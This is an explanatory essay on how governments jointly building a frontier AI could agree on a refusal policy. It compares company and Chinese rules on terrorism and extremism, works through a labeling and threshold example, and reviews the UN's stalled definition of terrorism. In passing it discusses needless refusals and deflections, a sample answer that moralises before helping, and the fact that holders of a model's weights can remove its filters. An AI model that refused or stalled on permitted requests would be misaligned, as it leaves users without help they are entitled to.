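# Contested definitions of harmful content and the problem of agreeing what a jointly built AI should refuse

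## What is a refusal policy, and how would a joint AI project adopt one?

A refusal policy is a set of written rules about which requests an AI model should turn down. A chatbot refuses a request when, for example, it tells someone who asks how to make nerve gas that it cannot help. The companies behind the best-known models all train them to refuse some requests, and they group those requests into harm categories such as terrorism, weapons, child sexual abuse and disinformation.

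A model can also withhold help less openly, by changing the subject or sending the user to an official website instead of answering. A refusal policy has to cover this deflection too, because the user still does not get the requested help.

Each company now decides what its own models refuse, within the law of the countries where it does business. Several researchers have proposed that governments instead work together to build a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current AI capabilities. The member states would own and oversee the project, and each would have a vote on its rules. They would presumably need a refusal policy acceptable to all of them. They would have to write it with words such as "terrorism" and "extremism", which their laws define differently.

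### Where developers set refusals

A usage policy is the set of terms a customer accepts before using a model. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms, but the terms by themselves don't affect what the model writes.

The refusal policy is one part of the behavior specification, a longer document on how the model should act, from its tone to its handling of conflicting instructions. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Companies use these documents in training, so the wording influences the model indirectly.

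Developers can use examples to train a model to follow a refusal policy. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, after which it will continue a bomb recipe about as readily as a cake recipe. Developers then collect requests together with the answers they want, including some refusals, and adjust the model to make such answers more likely. Next, they have the model produce several answers to the same request. Human raters, or a second model working from the specification, mark the best answer, and the developers adjust the model toward it. They repeat this many times.

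During training, a model learns what to refuse from many individual judgments about what the policy's words mean. Suppose raters are told to mark down any answer that supports terrorism, and one of them has to grade a eulogy for a dead guerrilla commander. The rater must decide whether a eulogy counts as support and whether the man was a terrorist. If the policy doesn't define these terms, the rater will use their own definitions, or a grading model will use those it picked up from its training text.

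Filters are separate programs, usually smaller models, that read the user's request or the main model's draft answer and block it if it looks like forbidden material. Developers can change a filter without retraining the main model, and they can run different filters in different countries. A filter still depends on somebody's labeled examples of what to block, so the problem of the eulogy remains. Filters also work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can leave the filter out and can often train away much of the refusal behavior too.

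Governments negotiating a refusal policy would mostly negotiate the text of the specification, but whoever prepares the examples and filters would have considerable influence over what that text means in practice.

### The joint project as proposed

The philosopher William MacAskill set out an unusually concrete plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note that includes a plain-English draft of the founding treaty. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He bases the plan on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global communications satellite network.

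The plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have industries that the supply of advanced chips depends on. Other countries could join later by buying equity, and MacAskill would encourage China to do so. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

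Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would hold 15% between them, and the rest would go to later joiners and to cooperating countries outside the project. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Passing one would therefore require the United States and at least five other founders.

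MacAskill counts "alignment targets" among the major decisions, by which he means fundamental aspects of the model spec. A refusal policy might fall under that heading, though he does not discuss refusals by name. The draft treaty refers to constraints on the constitution that the AI follows, and its one example is a rule against loyalty to any single country or person. That rule is plainly fundamental, but guidance on what counts as extremist material is harder to classify. Some members would call it fundamental, and others a detail for the staff. If it is a detail, a simple majority decides it, and the project adopts the American view of extremism.

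There is some reason to expect the narrower reading. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of the research that includes the plan, presents the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a relatively small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This is meant to make the project acceptable to Washington and keep it from getting bogged down. But deployment is also a major decision, so members unhappy with a model's refusals could accept defeat on the wording and then withhold their votes on releasing the model.

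Forethought's note gives two slightly different versions of the voting rule. One includes a separate count of founding members, while the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The difference matters considerably to a small founder such as New Zealand, which has as much say as the United States in a count of founders but very little in a count of shares.

Two other features of the plan make a shared policy more consequential. First, the project would contract the development work out to a company, possibly Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Governments would vote on the constraints, but the contractor's staff would presumably turn them into training examples and have discretion in how they did so. Second, members promise not to train frontier models outside the project, and the draft treaty would require approval for any training run above 10^27 floating-point operations,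 a measure of the total computation in the run. A member state that disliked the joint model's refusals would therefore have no easy way to build an equally strong rival, whereas a customer who dislikes what one company's model refuses today can try another company's.

The draft treaty addresses harmful requests once, when it defines a safe model partly as one that cannot help "rogue actors" carry out catastrophic plans, such as the use of novel bioweapons. None of the nine founders is likely to object to the part about bioweapons, but the draft does not define "rogue actor", a term that governments apply to one another's allies. The draft also calls the same island "Taiwan" in the list of founding members, which excludes it, and "Chinese Taipei" in the list of those invited to join later. Treaty drafters can switch names between paragraphs to avoid a dispute, but a model that answers the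 public all day has less room to do so.

MacAskill describes the plan as a tentative best guess, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and says he does not currently plan to take the work further. The plan is useful here because it specifies members, shares and a voting rule, so one can ask what those members would do with a disputed definition.

A second proposal starts from the opposite political premise, that the project should exclude the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions, proposes a project among "AI bridge powers", countries with strengths in AI research, data and computing but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. According to the memo, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity,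 China 15% and the European Union 5%. A mid-sized state therefore has to choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind. Abecassis and colleagues argue that such states could build competitive models of their own by pooling computers, researchers and data.

The blueprint's case rests partly on values. It lists as a drawback of dependency that the frontier states' values and design choices carry over into every application built on their models. It also notes that developers decide which behaviors to suppress in training and which cultural norms to build into a model's responses. A refusal policy is such a decision, yet the blueprint contains no voting rule and does not discuss refusals. It leaves most institutional choices to the founding members and calls for a governance structure quick enough to avoid lengthy consensus processes. It also assumes that the bridge powers share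 an interest in protecting their values and way of life. They may well share that interest, but the blueprint does not address what happens when members' values differ.

The blueprint suggests that members share the expensive first stage of training and that their domestic companies then concentrate on later work, including post-training, when developers teach a model to refuse. If each country did its own post-training, the members would have less to agree on, though they would still have to decide what the project itself releases and to whom.

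No joint project of either kind exists as of early December 2026, but interest in one has grown, partly because of events in June. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how the US government revoked foreign access to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos and Fable, and barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, then lifted both restrictions. Pooling resources to build frontier models is one of several responses under discussion, along with building national models, adopting existing models faster and seeking leverage in the supply chain.

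The closest thing to a real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which European leaders launched on December 2, 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, lists the initiating parties as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. They intend to create a non-profit research lab with access to public computing and more than €1 billion in initial funding, including €800 million that private partners have committed over five years. The lab's legal body still needs approval, and the lab should begin operations in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. EFAI is a public-private lab for open science and is much less ambitious than MacAskill's near-monopoly on AGI. But if it ever offers a general-purpose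 model to the public, someone there will have to decide what the model refuses.

### Contested concepts

Three friends split a restaurant bill. One had soup and water, another had steak and wine, and the third earns twice as much as the other two together. All of them want to be fair, and they would agree that it is unfair for one person to eat everything and pay nothing. But the first thinks a fair split means paying for what you ordered, the second thinks it means equal shares, and somebody may suggest that the rich friend should pay more. A dictionary will not settle this, because they already understand the word "fair" and disagree about what matters.

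The philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts of this sort, such as art and democracy, in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He argued that people use such a concept to praise something with several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different ways, and that each side knows others dispute its use of the word. Gallie thought these disputes were genuine and that people could support their positions with good arguments, even though no argument would end the dispute.

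Gallie had terms of praise in mind, so his account must be loosened to cover "terrorism", a term of condemnation. For refusal policies, it is enough to call a concept contested if its users agree on the word and on some clear cases but disagree, because of their values, about where else it applies. A contested word differs from a merely vague one such as "tall". A theme park can decide who is tall enough for its rides by painting a line on a post, because hardly anyone has a stake in where tallness begins. Someone can also draw a line for "fair" or "terrorist", but some of the people it affects will say that whoever drew it took a side.

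### The claim and its rival

One possible definition of terrorism, A, is violence against civilians for political ends, whoever commits it. Another, B, is the same except that it excludes acts in a struggle against foreign occupation. If a member of a doomsday sect who hopes to bring down a government asks a model for help bombing a commuter train, both definitions cover the request. Neither covers a bank robber's request for help with a safe, although the model may refuse it under some other heading. If someone asks for a recruiting speech for an armed movement that is fighting an occupying army and has also killed civilians, this is support for terrorism under A but may not be under B.

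When a user asks for the speech, the model can write it, refuse or deflect, and the user gets no speech if it refuses or deflects. Leaving "harmful" undefined doesn't avoid the choice, because the people who prepare the training examples then have to make it.

Two definitions of a harm can agree on the clear cases and differ on others, almost as a matter of logic. The claim that needs testing is that choosing between them in those other cases is a political decision. Engineers can measure how reliably a model follows definition A, or how often it follows B by mistake, but these measurements can't show which definition a project should adopt. That depends on whose violence one is prepared to excuse, and member states with different allies and histories will disagree about it.

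Some disputes over definitions are really about facts, such as whether a machine-written speech attracts any recruits. Evidence might settle those disputes, and a project could then choose the wording that prevents the most harm. But this works only to the extent that the members agree on what counts as harm, which is a large part of what they dispute about the speech.

The rival view accepts that definitions differ but holds that this matters little. People mostly ask models for help with code, homework and letters, where the definition of terrorism is irrelevant. Even within the harm categories, much of what a policy has to stop is clear, such as nerve agents, sexual images of children, or a plan to attack a named school. Legal systems also rely on disputed words. Courts regularly apply "reasonable" and "cruel", and legislatures passed laws containing those terms without first settling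 the philosophical disputes about them. On this view, the members of a joint project could agree on most of the policy, find tolerable wording for the rest, and go ahead with building the model. MacAskill's choice of founders lends the view some support, since nine allied democracies have less to disagree about than all the members of the United Nations.

The comparison with courts is weaker than it looks, because a court has a judge whose ruling both sides must accept, while a group of sovereign states has no such judge unless it creates one. Governments may also care a great deal about cases that are rare worldwide. Requests about one disputed border, for example, may be a tiny share of the world's traffic but come up daily in the two countries that share it. And if China accepted the invitation to join, the members would no longer be as like-minded as the founders were.

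Evidence can help decide between the two views. If the rival view is right, models from different countries should refuse much the same things, and diplomats who faced the same words in the past should have found a way around them. If the claim is right, negotiations should have stopped repeatedly over the same few familiar cases.

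## Which harm words do current AI policies leave undefined?

AI companies' policies already contain the words that a joint project would have to negotiate, mostly without defining them. A company can leave them undefined because its own staff decide later what they mean and nobody else has a vote. A joint project's drafters would probably still start from these policies, particularly if the project hired one of the large developers as its contractor.

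### What the policies contain

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic enforces the policy partly with automatic safeguards that can block an answer, so the policy's wording can affect both which answers users get and which accounts the company closes.

OpenAI released the newest edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that it has reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions new guidance on memory, personalization and human oversight, but no new definitions of harms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the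 new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The previous year's edition, *Model Spec* (2025), is therefore a reasonable guide to how the company words its bans.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) states what users may not do, and Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describe what the chatbot should not produce.

In China, the government writes the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. Article 4 lists the content that public AI services in mainland China must not generate. A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns that list into requirements that companies can test their models against.

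| Text | Terrorism and extremism | Disinformation | Whose law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Usage Policy | Bans both, defines neither | Lists banned acts, names no judge of what is false | Law of the user's jurisdiction, for illegal acts in general |
| OpenAI, Model Spec of 2025 | Names terrorism among severe harms; its "Definitions" section covers only technical terms | Top-level principles refer to manipulation instead | Allows changes to comply with local law |
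| Google, prohibited uses | Bans both, defines neither | Lists misleading claims made in order to deceive | "Applicable law", no country named |
| Google, Gemini app | Uses neither word; lists outputs such as calls to kill | Bans factual errors that could cause serious harm | "Legally protected" traits, no country named |
| China, Article 4 | Bans promoting either, defines neither | Bans false and harmful information that the law prohibits | Chinese law |

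AI policies differ in their verbs as much as in their nouns. Anthropic forbids users to "incite, facilitate, or promote" terrorism, while Google forbids content that "facilitates" it. A eulogy for a dead guerrilla commander might well promote his cause, but it is hard to see how it would facilitate terrorism. Two governments that agreed on who is a terrorist could still disagree about whether to allow the eulogy.

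Anthropic also bans "material support" for organizations and individuals associated with terrorism. The phrase comes from American criminal law, where one of the statutes that use it applies to foreign groups on the State Department's official list of terrorist organizations. Anthropic's policy doesn't adopt that list or any other, but a labeler trained in the United States might still use it.

The American companies limit their bans on extremism to cases involving violence. Anthropic and Google ban "violent extremism", and OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec has a rule against contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The Chinese government's Article 4 bans promoting extremism whether or not violence is involved. A sermon that only urges believers to shun secular schools would fall outside the American wording, but a Chinese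 official could apply Article 4 to it.

The rules on false information differ on whether intent matters. Suppose a user sincerely believes that a common vaccine causes infertility and wants an essay to warn other parents. Anthropic bans creating false or misleading health information, whatever the user believes. Google's use policy covers misleading claims about harmful health practices only when the user intends to deceive, so it seems to allow the essay. Google's Gemini guidelines would still rule it out, because they prohibit medical information that conflicts with "established scientific or medical consensus". That phrase, unusually, gives a standard for deciding what is false. Neither company gives one for politics, although Anthropic bans false or misleading information about candidates, parties and policies.

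Article 4 leaves fewer such gaps, since it refers the question of falsity to Chinese law. The national standard works similarly. Its annex sorts 31 risks into five groups and lists terrorism and extremism in the first, alongside subversion and separatism, without defining any of them. The AI rules can omit definitions because a single state also makes the other laws and regulates the companies. China's 2015 counter-terrorism law defines terrorism, and a company that is unsure can ask its regulator.

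Anthropic's policy brings in national law indirectly, by forbidding users to break the "applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". On a literal reading, someone who asks for a leaflet supporting a banned opposition party violates the policy in the country that banned it, but not in a neighbouring country where the party is legal. If a joint project copied this clause, its definition of terrorism would vary with each member's law.

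### Words the companies do define

Anthropic can define a term when it wants to. Its child safety rules define a minor as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction", which deliberately overrides national law. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child also uses 18, but it makes an exception where a country's law sets adulthood earlier, and Anthropic does not. A labeler in any country can apply Anthropic's definition to a user or character whose age is known.

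The company is nearly as exact about biological agents. It prohibits work to change their lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment, or resistance to detection and treatment. Biologists can argue about whether a particular experiment raises transmissibility, which is a question of measurement.

Anthropic addresses discrimination by listing traits, including race, religion, caste and disability. Google's Gemini guidelines instead protect people based on a "legally protected characteristic". India's constitution forbids discrimination by caste, but American federal civil rights law doesn't name caste, so whether Google's phrase covers it depends on which country's law the reader has in mind. Listing the traits removes this doubt, but people then have to argue over which traits to include.

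The companies define the terms that they can reduce to a number, a physical property or a list, and tend to leave terrorism and extremism undefined. One explanation is that any definition would bring them into conflict with someone. Whichever one Anthropic chose would either exclude a group that some government lists as terrorist or include a movement that some users admire.

The companies may have definitions that they don't publish. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the public Model Spec doesn't contain every internal policy distinction. OpenAI's labelers may well have internal guidance on what counts as a terrorist group, for example. A private company can keep such guidance to itself, but governments with a vote on the policy would ask to see it.

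### Rules that take a side

Some clauses are explicitly political. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to "analyze or identify specific content to censor" for a government organization. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which announced the rule, says it applies in every country where the company permits its products. Chinese law requires AI providers to find and remove illegal content. A Chinese company that used Claude to find such content on the state's instructions would be breaking Anthropic's terms while obeying Chinese law.

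Article 4 takes the opposite side just as plainly, requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and banning content that damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Neither text is presented as neutral, so a negotiator can at least see what the dispute is about.

Anthropic's ban on censorship also contains a disputed term, because it still permits "content moderation" that isn't used for a prohibited purpose. European Union law lets national authorities order a website to take down terrorist content within an hour. If the website then used a model to find other copies of a video named in such an order, a German official would call that moderation, while someone who thought the video was legitimate propaganda for a just war would call it censorship. MacAskill's plan for a joint project includes Germany as a founder, so this disagreement could arise even before China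 joined.

Anthropic has also narrowed its own ban on political content, which used to cover nearly all lobbying and campaign material. After users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research and civic education, Anthropic announced in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it would restrict only uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns. The change took effect a month later. Under MacAskill's rules, a joint project might have to treat the same change as a major decision and get several governments to agree first.

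Anthropic's policy already allows contracts that tailor its restrictions to the public mission and legal authority of some government customers. In a joint project, every member would be a government with a public mission, and each could ask for its own terms.

### From the rule to the model's behavior

A word in a policy becomes model behavior in five steps: someone writes the rule, someone writes examples of how to apply it, people or models label many more cases, developers train on the labels, and a threshold turns the result into a yes or no.

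OpenAI has described the first two steps in some detail. Dozens of its employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, and staff from research, law, policy and other departments approve the final version. They divide the text into hard rules, which customers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. They then add short examples, usually with one acceptable answer and one unacceptable one, and try to choose requests close to the boundary. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer supplies the plan, and the unacceptable one starts by asking the user to justify selling tobacco.

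An example like that tells a labeler much of what a definition would. The heading it belongs to, "Assume best intentions", could mean many things, but a labeler who has read the example knows what to do with a tobacco company and can guess what to do with a casino. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 edition is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when a case is hard. A contested word is difficult only in the hard cases, because people already agree about clear ones such as the train bomber.

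OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible inside the company, especially once people write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This is only somewhat encouraging for a joint project, because OpenAI's employees share an employer, while a country that loses an argument in a joint project could withdraw its chip factories.

The company also lists ambiguity as a usual reason for revising the Spec, particularly when "different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior".

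### One letter and two definitions

Suppose a joint project adopts Anthropic's rule against material support for organizations associated with terrorism. A user describes a group that breaks into a drone factory at night and smashes the machines, because it wants the government to stop exporting arms. The group has never injured anyone and takes care that the building is empty. The user asks for a letter appealing for donations to pay the rent on the group's office. (Anthropic has a separate rule against promoting violence toward property, which would probably cover a leaflet praising the break-ins. The letter only mentions the rent.)

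One team of labelers applies Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, under which serious damage to property counts as terrorism if it is meant to influence the government and advance a political cause. The group meets that definition, so the team counts the letter as material support and marks "refuse" as the right answer.

Another team applies Canadian law. The Criminal Code counts property damage as terrorism only if it is likely to kill or seriously injure people, endanger life or put public safety at serious risk. A separate provision covers disrupting essential services, but a drone factory is hardly one of those. The team therefore sees the group as politically motivated vandals. The letter might raise other legal problems, but the team doesn't consider it support for terrorism, so it marks "write the letter".

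Both teams then label the same 1,000 requests about groups that destroy property for political ends. Suppose the British team marks 900 as violations and the Canadian team marks 100. Developers train one model on each set of labels. When given the new letter, each model in effect estimates the probability that its labelers would call the request a violation. The estimate is about 0.9 for the model trained on British labels and about 0.1 for the one trained on Canadian labels.

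The developers must still choose the threshold at which the model refuses. Let a needless refusal cost 1 unit and let helping with a real violation cost w units. Helping then has an expected cost of p × w, and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper whenever

p > 1 / (1 + w).

If the developers think helping a terrorist group is four times as bad as turning away an innocent user, w is 4 and the threshold is 0.2. The model with British labels refuses, since 0.9 is above 0.2, and the model with Canadian labels writes the letter, since 0.1 is below it. The rule, request, training method and threshold were the same for both models.

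Changing the threshold won't reconcile them. To make the British-labeled model write the letter, the developers would have to raise the threshold above 0.9, which means treating a needless refusal as more than nine times worse than helping a terrorist group. The model would then help with many requests that both teams wanted it to refuse.

A joint project might try to be fair by drawing half its labelers from each country. In that case p is about 0.5, and the model refuses whenever w is greater than 1, meaning that the developers consider helping terrorists worse than a needless refusal, as almost any developer would. The model therefore follows the broader British definition, although half the labelers rejected it and the project's members never voted on it. A majority vote among labelers has a similar defect, because the result depends on which country supplied more of them.

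Filters often produce a score like p and compare it with a threshold that someone has set. The main model has no such threshold, but the rewards and penalties in its training have a comparable effect. Responses can also fall between a full answer and a refusal. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI replaced its guidance on the style of refusals with "safe completion" to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful. A model might offer general advice on fundraising letters and leave the group out. The labelers would then also have to decide whether this deflection was the right response.

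China's standards committee has set numerical requirements for this last step. A technical document it issued in 2024, from which the national standard developed, requires providers to write at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The questions it should answer have to cover topics such as China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing everything sensitive. These requirements are exact, but they wouldn't help with the rent letter, because somebody has to put it on one list or the other before the test begins. The British-labeled and Canadian-labeled models could both pass, each tested against its own lists.

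The members could settle the matter earlier, at the second step, by adding the rent letter to the policy as an example with an approved answer. They would then have to agree on that answer, a negotiation they could skip while the word was undefined.

### How closely models follow the written rules

All this assumes that a model does what its training labels taught it, but models do so imperfectly. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They split each document into separate statements, 46 for OpenAI and 49 for Anthropic, and had a language model write test requests for each statement. They kept 20 requests per statement, chosen to range from weak tests to demanding ones. A language model then judged whether each response complied with the statement.

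For their main measure, the researchers had each developer's model judge its own answers, reasoning that a company's model should at least follow the company's rules by its own judgment. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's result is weak evidence of how well Gemini follows its present policy, because the researchers tested it on 23 rules from 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot. The tested models are also old by now, and models fail more often on requests designed to probe a rule than on ordinary ones. Still, a government that had spent months negotiating the wording of a rule would be unhappy if the model broke it in a fifth of the tests.

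Some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. Under one of OpenAI's statements, the model should try to prevent imminent harm, but also offer only generic advice and disclaim expertise. In one test case, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because the instructions were too specific. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. They warned that the same thing could happen in training, where developers increasingly use such statements to reward a model. This rule was several sentences long, and nobody involved had a political stake in its meaning. The word "terrorism" gives a judge much less guidance, and its meaning is much more disputed.

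OpenAI has since built its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), using scenarios meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply more often than its older ones, though a small part of the gain comes from testing old models against new rules. The company gives several reasons why models still don't always comply. Training can lag behind revisions to the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and no training covers every situation users come up with. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

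Better training should narrow that gap, but it wouldn't settle the dispute over the rent letter. SpecEval's main measure couldn't detect the dispute. The British-labeled model would judge that its own refusal complied with the rule on terrorism, the Canadian-labeled model would judge the same after writing the letter, and both could score 100%. To find out which definition a model had learned, the member states would need test requests with answers they had already agreed on, starting with the letter.

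## Why have UN members not agreed on a definition of terrorism?

UN members have argued over the definition of terrorism since 1972, mostly about whether it should cover people who fight a foreign army on their own land and whether it should cover soldiers who attack civilians. Governments that want agreed answers for testing an AI on terrorism therefore can't take them from the UN.

### From the League of Nations to the drafts of 2002

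In October 1934 an assassin shot King Alexander of Yugoslavia in Marseille. Two of the suspected organizers were in Italy, and an Italian court refused to extradite them to France because it considered the crime political. France asked the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, for a treaty against terrorism, and the League adopted one in November 1937. The treaty defined terrorism as criminal acts "directed against a State" and meant to create a state of terror among particular people or the public. This definition left out anything a government did to its own population. Twenty-four governments signed the treaty, but only India, then under British rule, ratified it, and it never entered into force.

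After Palestinian gunmen seized Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics in September 1972 and eleven Israelis died, Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim asked the General Assembly to put terrorism on its agenda. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, a web page on the 2025 session, still reproduces the item's original 58-word title. The title began with measures to prevent terrorism and went on to the study of its causes, which "lie in misery, frustration, grievance and despair".

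The United States wanted a treaty against terrorism, but many newly independent states feared that it would outlaw movements like the ones that had freed them. In December 1972 the UN General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, for a resolution that upheld the legitimacy of national liberation struggles and condemned terrorist acts by colonial and racist regimes. The United States voted against it. The resolution also set up a committee, which last met in 1979 and never defined terrorism.

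In December 1994, UN members jointly declared that criminal acts intended to provoke a state of terror for political purposes are unjustifiable, whatever the cause. Every government could accept this, partly because each could decide for itself which acts were "criminal".

India circulated a draft of a comprehensive treaty in 1996, and that December the UN General Assembly created an Ad Hoc Committee on terrorism. The committee first wrote treaties on narrower subjects such as bombings and financing, and talks on India's draft began only in September 2000. This chronology comes from *International Terrorism* (2014), a briefing by the secretariat of the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, an intergovernmental body that advises its members on international law.

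The attacks of September 11, 2001 gave the talks new urgency, and within months the diplomats had working texts for nearly all of the 27 articles. The main gap was the exclusion clause, which would define whose acts the convention did not cover. Richard Rowe, the Australian diplomat who coordinated the talks, proposed one wording. The Organisation of the Islamic Conference (now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, or OIC), which has 57 member states, proposed another that differed by a few phrases. UN members had both texts by early 2002 and have never chosen between them.

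### What the draft would make a crime

Article 2 of the draft comprehensive convention contains the definition. A person commits the offense by unlawfully and intentionally causing one of three kinds of harm, by any means:

- death or serious injury to any person
- serious damage to public or private property, or to the environment
- damage to property that causes, or probably will cause, major economic loss

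The purpose of the act, judged by its nature or context, must also be to frighten a population or to force a government or an international body to act or refrain from acting. The article also covers credible threats, attempts, accomplices, organizers, and people who knowingly contribute to a group's offenses.

This definition is broad. Unlike British and Canadian law, it requires no political or religious motive, so it would cover a drug cartel that bombs a courthouse to stop an extradition. It also doesn't require that anyone get hurt. Article 2 would cover the group that smashes machines in an empty drone factory, because the group damages private property in order to change government policy. British law would cover the group too, but Canadian law would not. Anyone who raised money for the group might also be committing an offense.

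The definition also protects "any person", including soldiers. States had some reason to want this, because a definition limited to civilians would not have covered attacks such as the October 2000 suicide bombing that killed 17 American sailors on a warship refueling in Yemen.

But a definition this broad comes close to describing war, in which armies kill people to compel governments. The word "unlawfully" excludes some of this killing, since a soldier who obeys the laws of war doesn't commit murder by shooting an enemy soldier. The negotiators wanted a more definite limit, which the exclusion clause is meant to provide.

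### The two exclusion clauses

Both versions rely on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and consists largely of the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. It binds both sides, whoever started the fighting, and allows attacks on enemy forces but not on civilians.

The texts have the same first and last paragraphs. The first preserves the existing rights of states, peoples and individuals under international law. The last provides that the exclusions don't make any unlawful act lawful or prevent prosecution under other laws. The dispute is about the two paragraphs in between.

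| Question | Coordinator's text | OIC's text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts in an armed conflict fall outside the convention, if humanitarian law governs them? | Those of "armed forces" | Those of "the parties" |
| Does it mention foreign occupation? | No | Yes, as a situation that the exclusion includes |
| When do a state's military forces fall outside it on other official duties? | When other rules of international law govern what they do | When what they do conforms to international law |

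Suppose a foreign army occupies a province. Local fighters, organized under a commander, ambush a patrol and kill four soldiers to make the occupying government withdraw. The ambush meets Article 2 because the fighters killed people to compel a government. The occupier's courts would also call it unlawful, because they would treat the fighters as civilians who committed murder. The ambush is therefore terrorism under the convention unless the exclusion clause applies.

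Under the OIC's text, the exclusion applies because the fighters are a party to an armed conflict, the text explicitly includes foreign occupation, and humanitarian law governs the ambush. The occupier could still try captured fighters for murder under its own law, but the convention would not require other countries to treat them as terrorists.

Under the coordinator's text, the ambush is terrorism unless the fighters count as "armed forces" under humanitarian law. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions covers peoples fighting alien occupation and counts their organized units as armed forces if they have a responsible command. A Jordanian lawyer could cite it to argue that the ambush falls outside the convention. The United States, Israel and India have never ratified the protocol, and their lawyers would probably answer that only states have armed forces, which would make the ambush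 terrorism. Both sides would agree that the convention would not apply to the soldiers if the patrol had ambushed the fighters instead.

Now suppose the same fighters bomb a bus full of civilians from the occupying country. On the narrow reading of "armed forces", the coordinator's text makes this terrorism. The OIC's text still excludes it, because humanitarian law already governs attacks on civilians by forbidding them. Under that text, the bombing is a war crime but the convention doesn't apply. If it did, its parties would have to prosecute or extradite the bombers, and could not refuse extradition on the ground that the crime was political, as the Italian court did in 1934.

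If the occupier's air force also bombed a bus on purpose, both texts would leave that attack to humanitarian law. So the coordinator's text, read narrowly, treats the deliberate killing of civilians as terrorism when the fighters do it and as a war crime when the air force does it. The OIC's text treats it as a war crime in both cases.

The last row of the table concerns state forces outside armed conflict, such as soldiers in a country at peace who fire on unarmed protesters to frighten others off the streets. The coordinator's text excludes the shooting because human rights law governs the soldiers' conduct, even though the shooting breaks that law. The OIC's text excludes only conduct that conforms to international law, so a court could treat the shooting as terrorism under that text.

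### Resistance, state terrorism and attacks on civilians

Supporters of the OIC's text argue that a people's right to govern itself means little if they may not resist a foreign army that prevents them from doing so. In their view, a treaty that treats attacks on the occupying army as terrorism but exempts that army's own operations takes the occupier's side. Zahra Ershadi of Iran put the general position in 2023 on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries. She said that terrorism should not be equated with the struggle for self-determination of peoples under foreign occupation, according to the United Nations' *Describing New, Emerging Threats, Speakers Deliberate over Concluding Convention on International Terrorism*.

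Supporters of this view also fear that governments will call any opponent a terrorist. The Palestinian observer at the UN complained in 2024 that for Israel "anything a Palestinian does — short of dying — is terrorism", according to the United Nations' *With World Crises Much Different than Past Sessions, Legal Committee Deliberates Measures*. She pointed out that Israel had applied the label to UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The United States kept Nelson Mandela on a terrorism watch list until 2008, fourteen years after he became president of South Africa.

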